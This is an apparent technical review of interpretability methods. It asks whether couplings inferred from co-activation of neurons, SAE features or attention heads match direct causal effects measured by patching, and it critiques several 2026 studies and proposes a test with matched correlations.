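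In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, and that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still contribute different concepts on different tokens.

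Fitting the graph to neurons instead of SAE features would avoid several of the problems above. Neurons are part of the model, so retraining an SAE can't split, absorb or duplicate them, and there is no reconstruction error. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore compare a coupling between neurons in different layers directly with the weights.

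Deciding when a neuron is "on" is harder because, in many current models, its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs may have different effects. If a second component fires in both cases, an analysis that treats the activation as a single number may show no correlation. A three-state Potts model, with states for positive, negative and near zero, would keep the two signs separate but require four free couplings per pair instead of one.

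Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested sparsity by keeping only the most strongly activated neurons on each token. In a Qwen model that sends each token through a few specialised blocks of neurons, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using this rule to define which neurons are on would bring back the TopK problem, because exactly 320 would be on every time. A fixed threshold for each neuron would avoid this, but the model's choice of blocks would still create dependence, since neurons in the same block become available together.

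inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. For couplings, this has advantages and disadvantages. Two independent neurons that are each on for 21.5% of tokens fire together on 4.6%, so about 500 independent tokens would be enough to detect perfect exclusion, compared with millions for SAE features. On the other hand, thousands of neurons active at once leave many more possible neighbours for each neuron, and the data needed to recover a graph grow quickly with the number of real ones.

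*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) adapts the method of Bhalla and colleagues to attention heads, which are fewer than SAE features. It uses 2,000 examples and between 128 and 256 heads, and counts a head as on when its signal is above that head's own median, so every head is on for half the examples. This avoids the problem of rare firing, and a model with 256 heads has only 32,640 pairs to estimate. However, the median is an arbitrary threshold. If a head does something important on 5% of examples and only fluctuates on the rest, nine tenths of its "on" states are noise. Heads in different layers can act on one another, so the couplings between them could be causal edges, unlike those within a single SAE.

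## Do inferred couplings agree with causal patching?

If a coupling between components in different layers is a causal edge, changing the earlier component should change the later one. Researchers have compared co-activation statistics with interventions several times, but they usually measured total effects, effects on the model's output, or effects of whole groups of features. A coupling should not be expected to predict any of these. The clearest success was on small networks with known wiring, where the method still missed more than half of the connections.

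### Total and direct effects

Let A come before B in the network, and B before C. If a researcher changes A from $a$ to $a'$, C may respond to A directly, or it may respond because B has changed too. Write $C(a,b)$ for C's activation when A and B have the values $a$ and $b$, and $B(a)$ for the value B takes on its own when A is $a$. Then

$$\text{total effect}=C\big(a',B(a')\big)-C\big(a,B(a)\big),$$

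$$\text{direct effect}=C\big(a',B(a)\big)-C\big(a,B(a)\big).$$

An ordinary patch on A measures A's total effect on C, because everything after A recomputes. To measure the direct effect, the researcher also freezes B, the mediator, at its original value. Suppose B is 0.5A plus some variation of its own, and C is 0.3A + 0.8B. Raising A by 1 raises C by 0.7 in total, but only by 0.3 if B is frozen.

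A coupling should be compared with the direct effect, since both hold the other components fixed. In this example, A's coefficient is 0.3 when C is regressed on A and B, but 0.7 when C is regressed on A alone. Comparing against total effects therefore favours plain correlations over couplings. The coupling should also come from a regression on earlier components only, because a symmetric coupling mixes in the effect of shared targets.

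The patching experiment has to freeze the same components that the statistical model held fixed. If a researcher fits couplings among attention heads alone, the matching experiment freezes the other heads and lets the MLPs recompute. No measured feature lies between SAE features in neighbouring layers, so an ordinary patch measures the direct effect, provided it leaves the earlier layer's other features and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.

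Path patching measures how a direct effect between two components changes the output. In the first run, the researcher changes A, holds everything between A and C fixed, and records C's value. In the second run, the researcher restores A, sets C to the recorded value, and recomputes everything after C. The resulting change in the output is A's effect through its direct link to C. In the example, this effect is 0.6 if the output is twice C.

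### Where patching can mislead

Researchers used path patching to trace a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the circuit supplies the name "Mary". Near the end of the circuit, attention heads called Name Movers copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads make the Name Movers attend less to John, the repeated name. This task also shows several ways patching falls short as a standard for judging inferred couplings.

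A patching result depends on the run that supplies the replacement values. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) patched GPT-2 small on this task with three kinds of altered prompt. The strongest average effects were about 3.2 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) when the alteration replaced one name, 5.5 when it swapped both names, and 1.3 when it changed the subject of the second sentence. The strongest effects also appeared in different places. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that circuits traced with one prompt template do not always hold for paraphrases. A coupling fitted to a whole corpus has no reference run, so a fair comparison would average the direct effect over many replacements.

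Backup components are another problem. If a researcher switches off the Name Movers, the circuit's backup heads copy the name instead, so the output changes by less than the Name Movers normally contribute. This distorts total effects more than direct ones, because an experiment measuring direct effects can freeze the backup heads along with the other mediators.

But freezing B while A changes can put the network into a state that no text produces, because B normally responds to A, and the network may behave differently in that state. Different kinds of edit can also lead to opposite conclusions. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found SAE entries that never fired when their feature was present. Switching these entries off had no effect, but adding their directions to the activations strongly steered the output.

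Ordinary patches also can't determine direct effects in general. Suppose A and B are both 0 in the original run, B always becomes twice A unless we patch it, and the output is either $a+b$ or $a+b+a(b-2a)$. If we patch A to 1, B becomes 2, the extra term is 0, and both rules give 3. If we patch B alone, $a$ stays at 0, so the extra term is again 0. The rules agree on every patch of a single component, but if we set A to 1 and freeze B at 0, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1, so A's direct effect has opposite signs under the two rules.

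*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much single patches leave undetermined when the links between components are linear. If the output can be any cubic function of the components, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the space of cubic functions undetermined with two components and 71% with five.

To detect such interactions, they run the network with both components changed and calculate

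$$T=Y(a',b')-Y(a',b)-Y(a,b')+Y(a,b),$$

where $Y$ is the output. This is the same calculation as the double-mutant cycle in protein science. For pairs of S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads, $T$ was typically 2.6% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest value in a typical run reached 17%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small values. The contributions of these heads therefore nearly add up, which is good news for simple additive models. However, the experiment set the Name Mover's output by hand, so it did not test how the S-Inhibition head changes what the Name Mover writes, which is the edge between them.

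In the same study, a cubic model fitted to the single patches extrapolated badly. It predicted $T$ with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while assuming that $T$ was zero gave an error of 0.01.

### What natural activations leave undetermined

Recorded activations can also fail to determine the effect of a patch, most simply when two components are exact copies. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal on natural text, an output with that same value could be computed as $x_1$, $x_2$ or even $10x_1-9x_2$. Raising $x_1$ alone by 1 would then change the output by 1, 0 or 10, respectively.

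Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $H$ be the vector of activations on a natural input, $F(H)$ the output, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. For small changes, the average effect is

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ contains the output's sensitivity to each activation. Let $V$ be the set of directions in which natural activations vary, meaning all combinations of the differences between them. Now pick a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and a natural activation vector $x_1$, and define

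$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1).$$

On any natural input, $x-x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $F_\zeta$ gives the same output as $F$. But the gradient has changed by $\zeta$ everywhere, so the effect of the intervention is now $\alpha+\bar u^\top\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If $\bar u$ is not in $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make the effect any real number. Every correlation and regression coefficient stays the same, because these depend only on the recorded activations and outputs.

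Requiring $F$ to be smooth doesn't help, since the added term is linear. But with access to the network, one backward pass through the weights gives the true gradient for a prompt, which rules out all the alternatives at that point.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how widely the activations vary. The paper's experiments compared groups of at most 11 prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions, and almost all of a typical edit lay outside it. A million tokens of varied text would cover far more directions.

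However, natural activations can vary in every direction and still leave gaps. Suppose the activations for days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with coordinates $x$ and $y$. The function $c(x^2+y^2-1)$ is zero for every day but equals $-c$ at the centre. A common way to remove information about the day is to replace its activation with the average over all days. This average lies at the centre, where natural text provides no data. The same problem arises for effects on a later component instead of the output.

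Guo and colleagues also tested how well recordings predict the effects of interventions in practice. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capital cities and simple arithmetic. They switched off single SAE features and measured the change in the model's log-probability for the correct answer. They compared the direction of each change with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a probe, which was a linear regression of the log-probability on one feature's score at the last token.

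| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign | Probe predicts almost no change, gradient predicts some |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe does worse than a coin toss because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong. It reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, even if switching that feature off has an effect. A probe that predicted zero in 58% of cases and guessed at random in the rest would score 21%, so the low figures don't mean that the probe usually predicts the wrong direction.

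The probe also gets the size of the effect wrong. The gradient-based estimate of the effect of moving along a feature's direction was typically only 3–5% of what the probe's coefficient implied. For small movements, the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly, so the error was in the probe. Part of the gap arises because a straight-line fit across prompts differs from the model's local response. Another part arises because other activations vary with the feature on natural text, while the intervention leaves them alone. Controlling for those activations in the regression should reduce this second part.

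Unlike a coupling, the probe measures each feature without controlling for the others, so it is closer to a correlation. The experiment also measured effects on the output instead of effects on other features. The results are a good reason to distrust correlations as predictors of interventions, but they don't show whether couplings would predict them better.

### Recovering known circuits

Small networks built to contain a known circuit offer a better test, because the right answer doesn't have to be inferred from patching. Yin and colleagues tested their method, CircuitLasso, on InterpBench, a collection of such networks. CircuitLasso regresses each component on earlier ones with a lasso penalty, so it estimates couplings that should correspond to direct effects. They compared it with two versions of edge attribution patching, a plain one and one that averages gradients along a path between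 two inputs (integrated gradients). They scored each recovered circuit by the number of missed edges plus the number of false edges.

Across 17 tasks, CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors on average, compared with 2.98 for integrated gradients and 3.61 for plain attribution patching. For comparison, a method that never reported an edge would average 3.31 errors on the 16 tasks for which the paper lists the true circuit's size, because those circuits have 53 edges in total.

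| Method, on the 16 tasks | Missed edges per task | False edges per task | Total errors | Tasks where an empty graph does as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Attribution patching, plain | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.1 | 7 |
| Empty graph | 3.31 | 0 | 3.3 | – |

CircuitLasso found about 43% of the true edges, and about three quarters of the edges it reported were real. All of its false edges came from two of the 16 tasks. So a link it reports is fairly good evidence of an edge, but a missing link is only weak evidence that there is no edge. The attribution methods also missed many edges, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the tasks.

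The remaining task, with Mary and John, strongly affects the overall averages. Those averages imply about 16 errors on that task each for CircuitLasso and integrated gradients, and about 12 for plain attribution patching. Plain attribution patching therefore did best on this larger circuit, after doing worst on the small ones. One task can't establish a trend, but this result is a reason to be careful about extending the findings to full-sized models.

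The activations were also recorded on prompts unlike ordinary text. To give every method the same inputs, Yin and colleagues combined normal prompts with an equal number altered to break the behaviour under study. The altered prompts make the activations vary in the directions that matter for the task, and Guo and colleagues proved that natural data may not do this. Although CircuitLasso does not require patching, it benefited here from prompts designed for patching.

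The method's results on SAE features in GPT-2 small are harder to check, because nobody knows the true edges. Yin and colleagues describe one link, from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to a "-self" feature in layer 12, as spurious. At least one of their example sentences supports this. In "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature fires on "himself", two tokens before "hungry". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hunger feature that fires on "hungry" cannot have affected the "-self" feature. The two features are linked in the data because Yin and colleagues averaged each feature over the whole sentence.

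They also mention a link from an eating feature to a hunger feature one layer later, which they say runs in the wrong direction because people get hungry before they eat. But this link may well be real, because a mention of someone eating is a good reason for a model to represent hunger, regardless of which comes first in the world.

Yin and colleagues tested their feature circuits by ablating features in GPT-2, and the circuits accounted for its grammar judgements about as well as circuits found by an intervention-based method. But they tested individual edges by setting coefficients to zero in their own regression model, leaving GPT-2 unchanged. The edge test therefore shows which coefficients matter to the regression, but it doesn't test the links between features in GPT-2.

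### Correlations between patch effects

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tested links between pairs of locations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 120 locations (12 layers by ten tokens). For each example and location, they ran an altered prompt, restored the vector at that location to its value from the normal prompt, and recorded how much the score of the right answer recovered (the patch effect). They then computed correlations and partial correlations from a table of these patch effects, with one row per example and one column per location.

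Their couplings therefore link patch effects, not activations. Two locations correlate if restoring either one helps on the same examples. This can happen because one passes information to the other, or because some examples are easier to repair than others.

The researchers used half of the examples to pick four sets of 50 location pairs: those with the strongest correlations, those with the strongest partial correlations, random pairs, and pairs with weak correlations. On the other half, they patched the first location in each pair and measured the effect on the activation at the second. They also measured mediation, which they defined as how much more the output recovered when they patched both locations than when they patched only the second.

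| How the pairs were chosen | Average influence | Pairs with significant influence | Average "mediation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest correlation | 0.373 | 50 of 50 | 0.018 |
| Strongest partial correlation | 0.305 | 45 of 50 | 0.053 |
| Random | 0.122 | 29 of 50 | 0.073 |
| Weak correlation | 0.102 | 33 of 50 | 0.112 |

The most correlated pairs and the pairs with the strongest partial correlations both have much more influence than random pairs, but some of this advantage may be an artefact of the baseline. The study orders locations by layer and then by token, so some pairs run from a later token to an earlier one in a higher layer, and GPT-2 cannot send information that way. Only 3,630 of the 7,140 ordered pairs (51%) could have any influence. If the random pairs were an even sample of all 7,140, the average influence among the pairs that could have any would be about 0.24. The most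 correlated pairs would then have about 1.6 times as much influence as a random choice from those pairs, instead of three times as much, and the pairs with the strongest partial correlations only about 1.3 times as much.

Partial correlation did slightly worse than plain correlation, as the graphical lasso did in worms when researchers compared its links with the effects of stimulating neurons. This is a weak argument against controlling for other variables, though. Influence here is a total effect, since everything between the two locations recomputes, and plain correlation should predict total effects better. With only 50 examples for 120 variables, the covariance matrix also had no inverse, so the partial correlations depended heavily on the ridge term the researchers added.

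The selected pairs did no better than random pairs on mediation. The values for random pairs varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.72 around an average of 0.07) that the differences may be due to chance. A low mediation score is also not evidence against a link between two locations. If the first location affects the output only through the second, restoring the second alone is enough, and restoring both adds nothing. The score is then zero, as it would be if the first location did not matter.

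### When almost every feature is a target

Another study reports that causal effects and co-activation agree on more than 90% of features. This is weaker support than it appears, because chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells instead of text. Geneformer's SAEs have 4,608 features per layer. Kendiukhov switched off 120 features, one at a time, on 200 cells and recorded which features in later layers changed substantially and consistently. Between 91% and 95% of these causal targets were also targets in a co-activation graph for the same layers, which Kendiukhov takes as validation of both methods.

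But the co-activation graph contains nearly every feature, because a feature needs only one strong link to the earlier layer to be included and has thousands of possible partners there. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the companion study that describes these graphs, defines a strong link as two features firing together at least eight times as often as expected by chance.

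| Layers | Features in the co-activation graph | Share of all 4,608 | Share of causal targets in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

A random set of features would overlap with the graph almost as much as the causal targets do. The largest difference, between layers 0 and 5, is about 18 features out of 1,113. A few features never fire, so they are unlikely to appear on either list. Leaving them out raises the expected overlap to 89.6%, 95.0% and 91.8%, which puts two of the three observed values slightly below chance.

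Kendiukhov also did not compare individual pairs of features. The two analyses used source features chosen by different criteria, and no source feature appears in both. The overlap therefore shows only that features which respond to the ablation of some feature also co-activate with some feature. Even a pairwise comparison would have tested correlations rather than direct couplings, because the co-activation measure does not hold other features fixed. The ablations also measured total rather than direct effects, because later layers could respond to them.

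About 80% of the paper's edges should correspond to positive couplings, although the paper labels them inhibitory. It chose that label because switching off the source feature lowered the target, but this means the source was supporting the target.

### Switching off groups of features

Deng and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) group features that correlate strongly across a few prompts. Some groups correspond to concepts, such as a particular country, and others to relations, such as "capital city of". Switching off a group changes the model's answers in predictable ways. Amplifying one makes the model answer as if the prompt had been about something else, and amplifying a concept group and a relation group together combines the two changes. The groups also cover their concepts more completely than any single feature does.

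This shows that co-activation can find features that matter together, which is useful for controlling a model, but it is not evidence for links between features in a group. Suppose ten features each carry part of the information that a prompt is about France. They will fire together, and switching off all ten will remove France from the answer, even if none of them acts on another. Features that carry the same information from layer to layer would give the same result. To test a link inside a group, a researcher would have to change one feature and measure the others.

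### A test with matched correlations

A better test would compare pairs of components that have the same correlation but different couplings. Suppose two pairs both correlate at 0.64, but one has a large coupling and the other, made up of the two ends of a chain, has a coupling near zero. If couplings identify direct interactions, changing the first component should directly affect the second in the strongly coupled pair but not in the pair from the chain. Without matching on correlation, couplings could appear to predict direct effects merely because strongly coupled pairs also tend to be strongly correlated.

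The researcher would first fix the set of components, because this set determines which interactions count as direct. They would then estimate the couplings by regressing each component on earlier ones, using one set of documents. The two pairs of components in each comparison should match on how often the components fire and how many layers separate them, since both affect how well a coupling can be estimated and how large an effect is likely to be.

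Components that nearly copy each other need separate treatment because their couplings are unreliable. Grouping the results by how much of A's variance the other components don't explain would show whether couplings fail everywhere or only where the data are too weak to estimate them.

The direct effects should be measured on different documents. The researcher would replace A with its value from a randomly chosen token elsewhere, freeze the measured components between A and C, and record the change in C. For SAE features, it is better to record C before the threshold that sets small values to zero, because a feature that is already off cannot decrease further. The researcher would repeat this with many replacement values to avoid relying on a single reference run, and with a different kind of edit, such as setting A to zero, to see whether the result depends on the kind of edit.

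Pairs of features in the same layer can serve as controls because they cannot act on each other, so any direct effect measured between them would mean the experiment has a mistake. In networks with known circuits, the method should find the known edges. It would also help to compare couplings with scores calculated from the weights, such as TWERA. If those scores predict direct effects just as well, there is little reason to fit couplings.

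The main result would be the share of matched comparisons in which the pair with the larger coupling also has the larger direct effect. By chance, this share would be 50%. If the true share is 60%, about 260 comparisons would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. With 100 replacements for each pair, the test would take 52,000 patched runs, fewer than the 80,191 forward passes in Kendiukhov's study.

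A comparison with patching also needs to report two base rates. The first is the share of effects that have the more common sign. In Geneformer this was about 80%, so a coupling that predicts the sign correctly in 80% of cases does no better than always guessing the more common one. The second is the share of all pairs that have a direct effect. Suppose this is one in 1,000, and that large couplings pick out 90% of the real edges along with 1% of the other pairs. In 100,000 pairs they would find 90 real edges and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the reported edges would be real.

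None of the studies described here ran this test. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri came closest, since they chose pairs using one set of examples and patched them on another. But they did not match the pairs on correlation, their couplings were between patch effects, and they measured influence as a total effect.
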